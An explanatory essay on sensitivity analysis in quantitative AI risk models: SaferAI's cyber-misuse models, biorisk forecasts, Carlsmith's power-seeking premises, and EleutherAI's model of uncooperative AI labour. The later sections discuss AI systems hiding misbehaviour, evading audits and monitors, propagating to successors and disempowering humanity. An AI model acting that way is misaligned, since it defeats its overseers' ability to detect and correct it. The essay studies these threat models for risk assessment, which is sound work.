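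## Drivers found in models of AI misuse

The misuse example has the same four factors as a set of models of AI-enabled cyberattacks. SaferAI, an organisation that researches AI risk management, released those models in December 2025 with an analysis of which factors AI affects most. The most affected factor varies with the kind of attack, and the size of the effect depends heavily on whether people or language models supplied the estimates.

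### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine combinations of attacker, target and method, ranging from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to a state agency that steals military designs. Each model multiplies its four factors together.

The success probability is itself a product of the success probabilities for each stage of an attack. The team took the stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' objectives, and assumed that an attack fails if any stage fails. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the baseline without AI has 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group, a 6.4% success rate and about $0.8 million of damage per success, which gives about $102 million of damage a year.

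The team then estimated uplift, the increase in risk when attackers have AI. They used two benchmarks as evidence of what AI can do, Cybench (hacking-competition puzzles) and BountyBench (real software vulnerabilities). They asked what value each factor would take if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. The "state of the art" setting represents the best performance they knew of in October 2025, 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks. The "saturated" setting represents a hypothetical AI that can solve even the hardest tasks they used.

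Nine cybersecurity experts each made 50 estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario, then discussed them with one another and revised them. According to SaferAI's online account of the project, *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, this scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

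### Dividing the uplift among the factors

Shapley effects divide an output's variance. Murray and colleagues applied the same averaging rule to a different quantity, the change in the logarithm of expected damage when the factors move from their baseline means to their means with AI. Because the model is a product, switching one factor to its AI value always multiplies the damage by the same gain, whatever values the other factors have. Every order of switching therefore gives the same credit, and the Shapley formula reduces to

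credit = log(mean with AI ÷ mean without AI).

Each factor's share is its credit divided by the sum of all the credits, ignoring minus signs. In an invented case where AI multiplies the damage by 9:

| Factor | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 2 | 0.69 | 32% |
| Attempts per actor | 1.25 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Success probability | 3 | 1.10 | 50% |
| Damage per success | 1.2 | 0.18 | 8% |
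| All four | 9 | 2.20 | 100% |

The logarithm makes little difference here. Dividing the extra damage in dollars by the Shapley rule gives 32%, 11%, 48% and 9%.

The shares don't show how large the uplift is. Replacing each gain with its square root would cut the total gain from 9 to 3 and leave every share unchanged. Negative credits also change what a share means. If AI halved the number of attempts instead of raising it, and the other factors' gains stayed the same, the success probability would score 41%, but its credit would be 86% of the net change because the loss in attempts would cancel the gain in actors.

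### What the scenarios showed

AI at the October 2025 level raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. No factor was the largest driver across the scenarios, and a factor that was crucial in one could be negligible, or even negative, in another. The number of attempts per actor was never the largest driver. The simulated experts' reasons were that more attempts increase the risk of police detection and require more infrastructure.

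A few attack stages accounted for most of the rise in success probability. The study's summary lists three: getting into a network (initial access), running malicious code (execution) and doing the final damage (impact). Its detailed results add gaining higher permissions (privilege escalation) and moving between machines (lateral movement). Neither list holds in every scenario, and initial access has a negative score in some.

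The method also favours stages with lower baseline probabilities. To save the experts' time, the team didn't ask for new estimates of any factor with a baseline probability of 85% or more. Such a probability could increase at most 1.18-fold, whereas a probability of 50% could double. The team also set some preparation stages to 100%, so any help that AI gives with them can appear only as higher success in later stages or as more attempts. A low score for preparation is therefore not evidence that AI doesn't help with it.

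In the scenario with human estimates, privilege escalation accounted for most of the rise in success probability at the October 2025 level, and lateral movement for little of it. At saturation, the rise was spread more evenly across the stages. SaferAI also calculated where attackers fail most often, which can be a different stage from the one that contributes most to the rise. Suppose AI raises the success rate of one stage from 40% to 80%, and another stage stays at 50%. The first stage accounts for all of the uplift, but most failures now occur at the second. A defender would start with the first stage to undo AI's effect, or with the second to strengthen the main remaining obstacle.

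The estimated damage also rose more steeply with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores. SaferAI attributes this to BountyBench tasks being harder and more realistic. But the team had linked both the number of actors and the number of attempts to BountyBench. Linking the number of actors to Cybench instead would have moved some of the sensitivity to Cybench.

### Uplift and uncertainty are different quantities

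The Shapley shares explain a change between two sets of means, so they don't show which factor to research. If the first three gains in the invented case were known exactly and the gain in damage were uncertain, damage would account for 8% of the uplift but all of the uncertainty about it.

Murray and colleagues studied uncertainty separately, using Borgonovo's delta. They found that learning any one factor was not enough to explain the distribution of total damage, and concluded from this that all the factors contribute similarly. That conclusion doesn't follow, because in the misuse example no single input is enough either, yet delta is four times as large for damage as for the success probability.

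The ranges they published for the small-company ransomware scenario, which come from the simulated experts, allow a rough check. The table gives the 95th percentile of each factor divided by its 5th. It also gives the factor's approximate share of the log-variance, assuming independent lognormal factors:

| Factor | October 2025: ratio | October 2025: share | Saturated: ratio | Saturated: share |
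|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 34 | 45% | 13 | 33% |
| Actors | 16 | 27% | 12 | 31% |
| Attempts per actor | 8 | 16% | 10 | 26% |
| Damage (recovery costs only) | 7 | 13% | 4 | 10% |

The approximation seems adequate, because the four variances add up to within 3% of the variance implied by the published range for total damage. At the October 2025 level, the success probability contributes more than three times as much as damage. Delta would give a smaller gap, about two to one. At saturation, three of the factors contribute similarly, but damage still contributes much less.

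### When the estimator is a driver

At the October 2025 level, the models imply that AI would make espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies less harmful. The simulated experts gave the reason that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause, which is that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. This lowers the mean of a skewed factor even if its typical value rises.

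In the misuse example, damage per success has a median of $50,000 and a log-standard deviation of 1.5, so its mean is $154,000. Suppose a simulated expert thinks AI raises the median to $60,000 but gives a log-standard deviation of only 0.5. The mean then falls to $68,000, so damage gets a negative credit even though the expert expects the typical attack to do more harm. An analyst could detect this by repeating the attribution with medians, or by keeping the baseline's log-standard deviation and changing only the median.

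The small-company ransomware scenario is the only one with both human and simulated estimates. For probabilities, the two differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of actors, the simulated estimates were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply, so if the simulated estimates of actors, attempts and damage were each 54% lower, the total would be ten times lower. In some comparisons, the uplift in total damage was more than ten times larger with the human estimates than with the simulated ones.

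By contrast, moving from October 2025 AI to saturation raised the simulated experts' most likely total only from $103 million to $196 million. The choice of estimator can therefore affect the result more than the increase in AI capability does. The other eight scenarios use only the estimator that gave lower figures.

Nobody has yet compared either set of estimates with real incidents, so the human ones aren't necessarily right. One human expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. The mean of the human distribution also lies above its middle half, so a few very high values account for much of the gap. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for an AI that could solve harder tasks, which makes no sense if it can also solve all the easier ones.

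*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for simulated panels on the grounds that they are cheap, fast and reproducible. Those qualities would also make it easy to treat the estimator as an input, by repeating the analysis with different language models, personas and prompts.

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* suggested asking experts directly for the annual damage instead of breaking the problem down. SaferAI replied that narrow questions are easier to answer and that a single total would not show where the risk comes from, which its Shapley analysis is meant to do. The commenter's stronger objection was that experts who agree on the parts but disagree on the total must disagree about the model. SaferAI answered that such experts may be imagining different scenarios.

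The objection matters for the ranking because the model treats its factors as independent and its defences as fixed. Profitable attacks could attract more attackers, and heavy losses could lead companies to spend more on security, but neither response can appear as a driver in SaferAI's results.

### AI since October 2025

AI now performs well above the study's "state of the art". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts the best Cybench score at about 93%, compared with the 55% that SaferAI used. It also reports that no model released before April 2026 had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, but that two models released that month have. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 3 of 10 at first and 6 of 10 in a more recent evaluation.

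For Cybench, SaferAI's saturated setting is now the closer match to real AI. This favours the attributions from that setting, in which no factor or stage dominates as strongly. However, the human experts were least certain about the saturated setting, because they were estimating the effects of AI that didn't yet exist.

### A later cyber model

Anterola and colleagues built their own model on SaferAI's methodology. They start from an estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year and divide it among ten kinds of attack. They then estimate that an AI as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year if it were available to the public through its developer's servers. They give point estimates without a Monte Carlo analysis, but the variations they report can serve as a rough tornado chart:

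| Assumption | Range | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the AI | Vetted customers only, to anyone who downloads it | $0.32 billion to $136 billion |
| Present cybercrime damage | $100 billion to $1 trillion | $14 billion to $136 billion |
| Share of the added harm from common attacks that defenders' AI prevents | 75% to none | $31 billion to $68 billion |
| Success rate in the simulated network attack | 0 to 60% | $50 billion to $68 billion |

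Only the last row is based on a direct test of the AI, and it matters least. The first row matters most, but its values are the researchers' own assumptions about how well vetting and other safeguards keep attackers out.

Anterola and colleagues compare the added harm with a reference level of $1 billion a year. Across the whole range for present damage (the first row), the added harm from public access exceeds this level, while the added harm from access for vetted customers stays below it. The harm from public access would fall below $1 billion only if present damage were about $7 billion or less, but US victims alone reported $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI's complaint centre in 2024.

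Common attacks such as phishing account for 73% of the added harm. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this is a modelling choice, because they chose the figures for the ten kinds of attack to add up to $500 billion. They also point out that two estimates of the success rate of attacks on large organisations conflict. The simulated network attack gives 60%, while multiplying stage probabilities from SaferAI's study gives 8.4%. Using the lower figure would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, so the conflict matters much more for studying skilled intrusions than for using the total.

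### Biological misuse

Murray and colleagues designed their methodology to cover biological weapons as well, and SaferAI has begun applying it there. Anterola and colleagues set out the structure of a biological model but could not produce a risk estimate, so the model has no ranking of drivers. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody can check risk estimates against experience.

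In the model by Anterola and colleagues, an attacker must complete several stages. Some depend mainly on information, and others on materials and practical skill. Most existing tests measure AI's help with information, and scores on some of them are already near the maximum. Anterola and colleagues argue that even large gains in this kind of help may add little to the risk while the practical stages remain difficult.

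This is because the stages differ in how much they can improve. A stage's success rate can rise by at most a factor of 1.25 if it starts at 80%, but by up to a factor of 50 if it starts at 2%. Anterola and colleagues therefore want experts to estimate AI's effect on the practical stages, and warn that automation may already be making those stages easier. They add that a model with only one route through a stage understates the risk if attackers have alternatives.

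Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey that asked for the total risk directly, as SaferAI's critic recommended. The respondents were 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters. According to the study's abstract, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several specified capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. These two totals give a fivefold uplift but can't show which stages of an attack would account for it.

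## Drivers found in models of misaligned-AI catastrophe

Almost all the inputs to models of misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers didn't intend, are judgments. These models have no baseline like the existing crimes that models of AI misuse can start from. In 2017 Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum drew a fault tree of the ways a self-improving AI could cause a catastrophe. They based its structure on published arguments and offered it as a foundation for later estimates. The best-known later model is simpler and multiplies six probabilities. Most importance measures can't distinguish between inputs that are only multiplied together, so the inputs have to be ranked by how much people disagree about each one.

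### Six premises in a chain

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070 and so destroy its long-term potential. The argument concerns AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that confer power, makes and carries out plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

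| Premise | Probability | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI becomes possible and affordable to build | 65% | 1.5 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 1.25 |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 2.5 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 1.5 |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 2.5 |
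| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 1.05 |

The product is 5.1%. Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10% in May 2022.

In fault tree terms, the six premises form a single minimal cut set, so every premise has a Fussell–Vesely importance (FV) and an elasticity of 1. Risk achievement worth (RAW) differs between premises because it equals one divided by the premise's probability. Learning that premise 3 is true would raise the estimate from 5% to 13%, and so would learning that premise 5 is true.

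RAW also depends on how finely the author divided the argument. If premise 3 were split into two premises with a probability of 63% each, the total would stay the same, but each would have a RAW of 1.6 and rank well below premise 5.

Carlsmith entered low and high values for the premises and got overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and on which considerations were prominent at the time. These ranges show how unstable the overall probability is, but not which premise causes the instability.

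### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, the funder that employed Carlsmith, asked other researchers to review the report and estimate the same premises. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project, puts their estimates into an interactive model and gives the median total as 9.15%. That figure is probably the product of the median estimates for each premise. Nine reviewers published estimates for all six premises, and the median of their totals is 3.5%.

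MTAIR also fitted a distribution to the spread of answers on each premise and drew from the six distributions independently. About a tenth of the resulting totals exceed 17% (15% in a later passage), and half are below 1%.

The nine full sets of answers can show which premises the disagreement comes from. Each premise's share is the covariance between the logarithm of its probability and the logarithm of the overall probability, divided by the variance of the logarithm of the overall probability. These shares add up to 100% even if reviewers who are pessimistic about one premise are also pessimistic about others.

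| Premise | All nine reviewers | Without the lowest total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible to build | 1% | 20% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 9% | 2% |
| 3. Alignment is hard | 48% | 25% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 6% | 17% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 36% | 25% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 0% | 11% |

Premises 3 and 5 lead in both columns, but much of their lead comes from one reviewer, who gave them probabilities of 0.1% and 0.5% and reached an overall probability of about 1 in 5 million. Without that reviewer, the disagreement is spread over five premises, and eight opinions are too few to rank premise 3 above premise 1 confidently.

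A separate group of superforecasters, who have unusually good records on shorter-term questions, gives stronger evidence about premise 5. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports that they gave the six premises probabilities of 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These are higher than Carlsmith's own probabilities for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. The largest gap is on premise 5, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times theirs, compared with 2.6 times on premise 4 and 2.4 times on premise 6.

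Evidence about how well people can contain a misbehaving AI could narrow the disagreement over premise 5. No experiment would settle the disagreement over premise 6, because that premise is partly an ethical question, as Carlsmith points out.

The superforecasters' median answers for the premises in the chain multiply to 0.2%, but their direct estimate of the total was 1%. These figures don't necessarily contradict each other, because medians of separate questions needn't multiply to the median total. Still, the method of combining the answers changes the headline estimate fivefold, which is more than any premise except the fifth contributes to the gap with Carlsmith.

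### One survey, two headline estimates

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates, writing as Froolow, argued that analysts had overestimated the risk by ignoring uncertainty about the premises. The essay was an entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker that had said an estimate as low as 3% would substantially change its plans.

Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk. The questions assumed that human-level AI gets built, which removes premise 1, and added the premise that nobody deliberately orders the AI to do something catastrophic. The typical answers multiplied to 18.7%. Bates then picked one person's answer to each question at random, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. Their geometric mean, calculated on odds, was 1.6%, which became the essay's headline estimate.

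The geometric mean is low because one very low answer makes a product small, and no high answer can make up for it. Suppose two premises are each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median of these is 9%, but the mean is 25%, the same as the product of two premises at 50%.

MTAIR uses this point to reject the conclusion that the risk is lower. Its model starts from Carlsmith's figures and makes all six premises steadily more uncertain. The median total risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changes. If the premises are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means, however wide the distributions are. The mean falls slightly because the model holds each premise's median fixed instead of its mean.

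Someone who wants the probability of catastrophe needs the mean. If a bag holds one coin that always lands heads and 99 that never do, the chance of heads from a random coin is 1%, even though the median coin has no chance of landing heads. Bates borrowed the sampling method from a paper on why humans have detected no alien civilisations. That paper estimated the chance that the number of civilisations is below one, which depends on the lower tail, so extra uncertainty did change its answer.

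Framing the argument around survival reverses the effect. Suppose humanity survives only if it solves two problems, and each has a 10% or 90% chance of being solved. The chance of catastrophe is 99%, 91%, 91% or 19%. The median is 91%, compared with 75% if both chances were exactly 50%, so uncertainty now appears to raise the risk. The mean is 75% either way. An analyst who reports medians can make uncertainty look reassuring or alarming by choosing how to state the premises.

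In the comments on the forum version of *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates calculated that the arithmetic means of the survey answers multiply to 9.74%. Whether the estimate falls below the Future Fund's 3% therefore depends on how the answers are summarized. Changing the typical answer for any single premise would not move the estimate across 3% as easily.

Even the 9.74% figure was calculated as if people's answers to different questions were unrelated. According to Bates, 10 of the 42 respondents gave a total of 19 probabilities below 10%, and five of them gave more than one. Mixing everyone's answers at random would put at least one such answer in about 38% of the simulated estimates, whereas only 24% of the real respondents gave one. Random mixing therefore produces too many low estimates, and Bates acknowledges that the method is "incredibly brittle" when inputs are correlated.

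A commenter objected that the survey can't distinguish between two kinds of respondent. One is certain that the chance of survival is 50%, and the other thinks survival is equally likely to be almost assured or almost impossible. Both would answer 50%. The spread of the simulated results therefore measures how much people disagree, not how likely it is that the world is a low-risk one.

### Which premise Bates's tests favour

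The essay's "sensitivity analysis" repeats the calculation with answers from the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, and then with adjusted figures from Carlsmith and the reviewers. In both cases 35–40% of results are below 3%, compared with about half in the main analysis. This tests whether the distribution stays lopsided when the data change, but it doesn't rank the premises.

Elsewhere in the essay, Bates ranked the premises by separating the simulated results into "safe" worlds, with a risk below 3%, and "dangerous" worlds, with a risk above 35%, and plotting the answers that produced each group. A premise is informative if its two plots differ. The method resembles scenario discovery, but it examines only one input at a time.

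The plots differ most for the premises that nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe and that the AI can disempower humanity. Bates sets the first aside because most people may die anyway if someone does order a catastrophe. The model classes that outcome as "safe" only because the competition was about AI that is out of control. The remaining premise, disempowerment, concerns how well people can contain a misbehaving AI.

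However, the essay's summary and conclusion name the difficulty of alignment, not containment, as the best early sign of which kind of world this is. The plots and the comparison between experts and everyone else support containment better. The experts' typical answers multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for everyone else. Their higher probability of disempowerment (76% compared with 57%) accounts for about three-fifths of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Their answers about deliberate orders account for nearly another quarter, although Bates attributes almost all of the gap to disempowerment.

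### Cooperative and uncooperative AI labour

In 2026 EleutherAI, an AI research group, published a model that tracks the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI, rather than a sequence of events that must all happen. It divides this labour into cooperative and uncooperative parts. Labour is uncooperative if later, better audits would flag its behaviour and it tends to pass that behaviour on to its successors.

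Four quantities do most of the work:

- Leakage is the rate at which cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative AI.
- Self-propagation is how well uncooperative AI reproduces itself, relative to cooperative AI.
- The evasion advantage is how productive uncooperative AI is at avoiding detection, relative to cooperative AI at detecting it.
- The fix rate is how fast developers correct the misbehaviour they have found.

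Once human labour has become negligible, the uncooperative share settles where

share = (1 − fraction fixed) × (leakage × cooperative share + self-propagation × uncooperative share) ÷ total production.

In the central case, leakage is 0.062 and self-propagation is 1. The uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%. At that point developers fix about 19% of misbehaviour, and total production is 0.96 because blocking bad output wastes some labour. The right-hand side is 0.81 × (0.062 × 0.75 + 1 × 0.25) ÷ 0.96, which is about 0.25, the same as the uncooperative share.

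EleutherAI calls any share above 10% high-risk. When it drew seven of the parameters at random from plausible ranges, the share was below 10% in 35% of the samples.

Uncooperative AI also hides its own misbehaviour, so a larger share makes detection harder and helps the share grow further. This feedback makes the central case fragile. The last column below comes from solving the published equations, with the other parameters at their central values:

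| Parameter | Central value | Value that brings the share down to 10% | Rise that leads to full takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-propagation | 1 | 0.7 | 3–4% |
| Leakage | 0.062 | 0.03 | About 30% |
| Evasion advantage | 2 | 0.7, if systems also become easier to observe | About 65% |

EleutherAI likewise concludes that leakage and self-propagation matter more than evasion. For small changes, self-propagation is by far the strongest driver.

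EleutherAI gives the evasion threshold in two ways. In the text, the evasion advantage must be below 0.7, but according to a figure caption, a monitoring advantage of "about 3x" is enough. Read literally, the caption would mean an evasion advantage of about 0.33. The two agree only if "3x" means a threefold improvement on the central value of 2, since 2 ÷ 0.7 is about 2.9.

The text also omits a second parameter change. AI systems become harder to observe as they grow more complex, even if none of them is trying to hide. Lowering the evasion advantage to 0.7 alone leaves the uncooperative share at about 20%. The share falls to 10% only if monitoring also becomes about three times as productive relative to that growing complexity. EleutherAI mentions elsewhere that its calculation changes both parameters, but a reader who took the 0.7 alone would overestimate the benefit of getting ahead of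 deliberate evasion.

Developers could instead fix known problems about six times faster, which would also bring the share down to 10%. Even an extremely high fix rate would only lower it to about 8%, because developers can't fix problems they haven't found.

### The strongest drivers are the least measured

The fix rate has the best supporting data. EleutherAI estimated it from five of Anthropic's published model reports, in which known kinds of misbehaviour halved about every four months.

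The estimate of leakage has a weaker basis. EleutherAI combined an observed misbehaviour rate of about 2.5% with a guess that audits catch half of all misbehaviour, then assumed that all misbehaviour reproduces itself, though almost none does today. If only a tenth did, the uncooperative share would end up at about 1.5% instead of 25%.

EleutherAI had no measurement of self-propagation and set its central value to 1 because it saw no clear reason for either kind of AI to have an advantage. It then sampled values between 0.85 and 1.35. More than 60% of that range lies above the level that causes a takeover in the central case. The 35% of worlds that end well is therefore largely a result of the range chosen, and a range centred on 1 would have given a higher figure.

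The sampled range also excludes two of the three values in the table that bring the share down to 10%. It includes the one for leakage, but self-propagation never falls to 0.7, and neither does the evasion advantage, whose range starts at 0.73.

EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* says the most important thing to find out is how leakage and self-propagation will change once misbehaviour no longer needs human help to spread. It recommends keeping old models and testing them again with newer audits. If each new audit finds more misbehaviour in the same model, the earlier audits missed some. Once new audits stop finding more, researchers have a reasonable estimate of the true rate, which would help them estimate leakage. Self-propagation is harder to estimate because it depends on strategies that uncooperative AI may not have discovered yet.

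Just watching the misbehaviour rate helps less. In the model, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour contributes as much as human labour. But for every path that ends well, there is one that ends badly whose observed misbehaviour rate stays within two percentage points of the good path's.

### How structure decides what can be a driver

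The models have different structures but two similar drivers. The first is how often developers produce misaligned AI by accident, which is premise 3 in Carlsmith's chain and leakage in EleutherAI's model. The second is whether people can control misaligned AI, which is premise 5 in Carlsmith's chain and the contest between monitoring and evasion in EleutherAI's model. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Bates adapted Carlsmith's premises and both surveyed people with a strong interest in AI risk.

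Other candidates can appear in only some of the models:

| Possible driver | Carlsmith | Bates | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When advanced AI arrives | Premise 1 | Assumed to arrive | No effect on the outcome |
| Deliberate misuse | Left out | Separate premise | Left out |
| Misaligned AI reproducing itself | No separate premise | No separate premise | Strongest driver |

EleutherAI measures progress by the growth of AI labour instead of by the calendar. Under this measure, faster development leads to the same outcome sooner, so the speed of development can't rank as a driver, however much it matters in reality. Speed could change the real outcome if, for example, regulators needed a fixed number of months to respond.

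A chain also leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the example of developers releasing a dangerous system by accident, and would add a percentage point or two for such cases. Adding two points brings the total to 7.1%. The FV of each premise then falls from 100% to 72%, and the missing routes, which previously had no score, get 28%. In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) makes a related criticism of "linear" models built from layers of protection. Grossi argues that, for someone with no reason to favour any particular probability, the relationships between the layers make catastrophe more likely than it first appears.

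People's response to danger is hard to rank in any of these models. EleutherAI assumes that policy and the share of effort spent on safety never change, even if observed misbehaviour rises sharply. Carlsmith considers early warnings and the reaction to them, but includes them in the probabilities of premises 4 and 5. Someone who thinks governments would act after a first serious incident and someone who thinks the AI would be too weak to do much damage could give premise 4 the same low probability. Giving the response its own premise would separate those two views and let an analyst calculate how strong the response must be to change the result.

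## Checking a sensitivity analysis used in a policy dispute

When a model informs a contested policy, both sides may publish sensitivity analyses, and each can choose inputs and ranges that favour its own conclusion. Sensitivity auditing is a checklist for judging these analyses as well as the model. It applies to long-running disputes over the cost of climate change and to newer ones over how soon AI will automate AI research.

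### The seven rules of sensitivity auditing

*What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposed seven rules for checking models used in policy. Andrea Saltelli and Silvio Funtowicz later explained the rules to a wider audience in *When All Models Are Wrong* (Issues in Science and Technology). They compare the process to a tax audit because it happens after the modellers have finished and is meant to keep them honest, not to improve the model.

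| Rule | In plain words | Sign that someone has broken it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check for rhetorical use | A model should make the issue clearer, and readers should know who gains from its answer | Informed outsiders can't follow the model, and its owner benefits from the result |
| 2. Hunt for assumptions | List everything the modellers took for granted, including choices made before the modelling began | The documentation gives parameter values but no reasons for the model's structure |
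| 3. Detect "garbage in, garbage out" | Nobody should shrink or inflate uncertainty to reach a preferred answer | Results have more digits than the evidence supports, or ranges have no source |
| 4. Find sensitive assumptions before critics do | Publish the sensitivity analysis with the result | The analysis appears only after someone attacks the result |
| 5. Aim for transparency | Outsiders should be able to understand the calculation and repeat it | The code or data are unavailable |
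| 6. Do the right sums | Model the question that people actually disagree about | The analysis covers easy uncertainties in detail and leaves out the main objection |
| 7. Focus the analysis | Vary all the inputs together and study the output that matters for the decision | The analyst moved one input at a time from a base case, or tested each submodel separately |

A Dutch study of power lines shows why the second rule matters. In 2000 the Health Council of the Netherlands found a fairly consistent association between childhood leukaemia and living near overhead lines. The government asked its public health institute how many cases this would mean if the lines caused the disease. The institute estimated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a national total of 110. Researchers later found 35 assumptions behind that figure, and a group of experts ranked them by their likely effect on the result.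 They ranked highest the assumption that the lines cause leukaemia at all. An analysis that varied only the numbers in the calculation would not have tested it.

The experts also scored how well founded each assumption was, which auditors call its pedigree. The scale runs from a crude guess at the bottom to a large sample of direct measurements at the top. In the Dutch study, the most influential assumptions had the weakest pedigree. Saltelli and colleagues recommend looking hardest at assumptions that combine high influence with weak pedigree.

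A range can be wrong even when it has a source. The safety model for the proposed nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada used a range of 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year for water seeping through the rock. Researchers then found traces of fallout from atomic bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year. A sensitivity analysis restricted to the original range could not have tested that value.

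An analysis that breaks a rule deserves suspicion, but its result may still be right. Interested parties can also use the rules for their own ends. Saltelli and Funtowicz acknowledge that opponents of a regulation could demand audits simply to delay it, and Saltelli and colleagues cite tobacco companies that exaggerated the uncertainty about smoking. An auditor should therefore apply the same rules to the critics.

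### How many published analyses vary one input at a time

A 2019 survey by Saltelli and colleagues measured how often researchers break the seventh rule. The team found about 6,000 journal articles from 2012 to 2017 that mentioned sensitivity analysis, models and uncertainty, and took the 20 most-cited in each of 19 fields. After removing duplicates, they reviewed 324 articles and kept 280. Of these, 34% varied one input at a time, 41% used a global method, and 25% had no sensitivity analysis or didn't make the method clear.

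Varying one input at a time is adequate for a linear model, but only 7% of the articles clearly used one. Another 61% used a nonlinear model, and the rest were unclear. More than 70% of the articles in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 10% in pharmacology and toxicology. In medicine, researchers often varied all the inputs together to estimate the total uncertainty, but then ranked the inputs with a one-at-a-time tornado chart.

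The share of analyses that the survey found inadequate depends on what counts as a failure. The abstract gives 42%, and the conclusion gives "up to 65%", or just over 20% if every model that might be linear is in fact linear. All three figures are well below the 96% that Saltelli gave in 2016. An automated search in the same paper found a smaller share of global methods than the manual review did. According to the paper, such a search misses simple global methods and counts articles that use "sensitivity analysis" to mean something else. The manual review covers only highly cited work, which may be better than average.

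### The Stern Review

In 2006 a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of the economics of climate change for the British government. It estimated that unchecked climate change would cost the equivalent of a permanent 5–20% cut in consumption per person, starting immediately. This estimate supported strong, early action to reduce emissions.

Much of the harm in the estimate lies far in the future, so the result depends on the discount rate, which sets how much future losses count today. Economists usually build this rate from two parts:

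discount rate = pure rate of time preference + (elasticity of marginal utility × growth in consumption).

The first part gives less weight to people's welfare just because they live later. Stern set it at 0.1% a year, mainly to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. At that rate, a loss of welfare in 100 years counts for 90% as much as the same loss today, compared with 23% at a rate of 1.5%. The second part is included because an extra dollar matters less to richer people, and future people will probably be richer.

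The economist William Nordhaus criticised Stern's discounting as implausible. According to Issues in Science and Technology, Stern's team did its sensitivity analysis only after this criticism, which would break the fourth rule. The team reported the results in a postscript with a technical annex. Most of the changes it tested slightly lowered the bottom of the damage range and raised the top. The exception was a high pure rate of time preference, which the team considered ethically implausible.

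Critics ran their own tests in *The Stern Review: A deconstruction*, using a simple model calibrated to reproduce Stern's damage estimates. Changing a single parameter within a reasonable range could cut the estimated damage by as much as 84%, from a loss of 5–20% to one of 0.8–3.2%. The discount rate was only one of the influential parameters. The paper most emphasizes the assumption that each region's vulnerability to climate change stays constant, which leaves little room for people to adapt.

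Saltelli and Béatrice D'Hombres reviewed the dispute in *Sensitivity Analysis Didn't Help* (2010). They argued that the analyses had settled nothing, because each side could choose which inputs to vary and over what ranges. Both sides also varied only one input at a time and applied highly uncertain numbers, such as discount rates, over two centuries as if they were certain. According to Saltelli and colleagues, both sides appeared to be using models to promote views they already held.

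The criticism of one-at-a-time analysis matters here because the inputs interact. Suppose climate change causes the same loss of welfare every year. Extending the calculation from 100 years to 200 raises the total loss by 90% if the pure rate of time preference is 0.1%, but by only 23% if it is 1.5%. Someone who tested the time horizon at only one of these rates could conclude that it matters a lot or that it matters little, depending on which rate they used.

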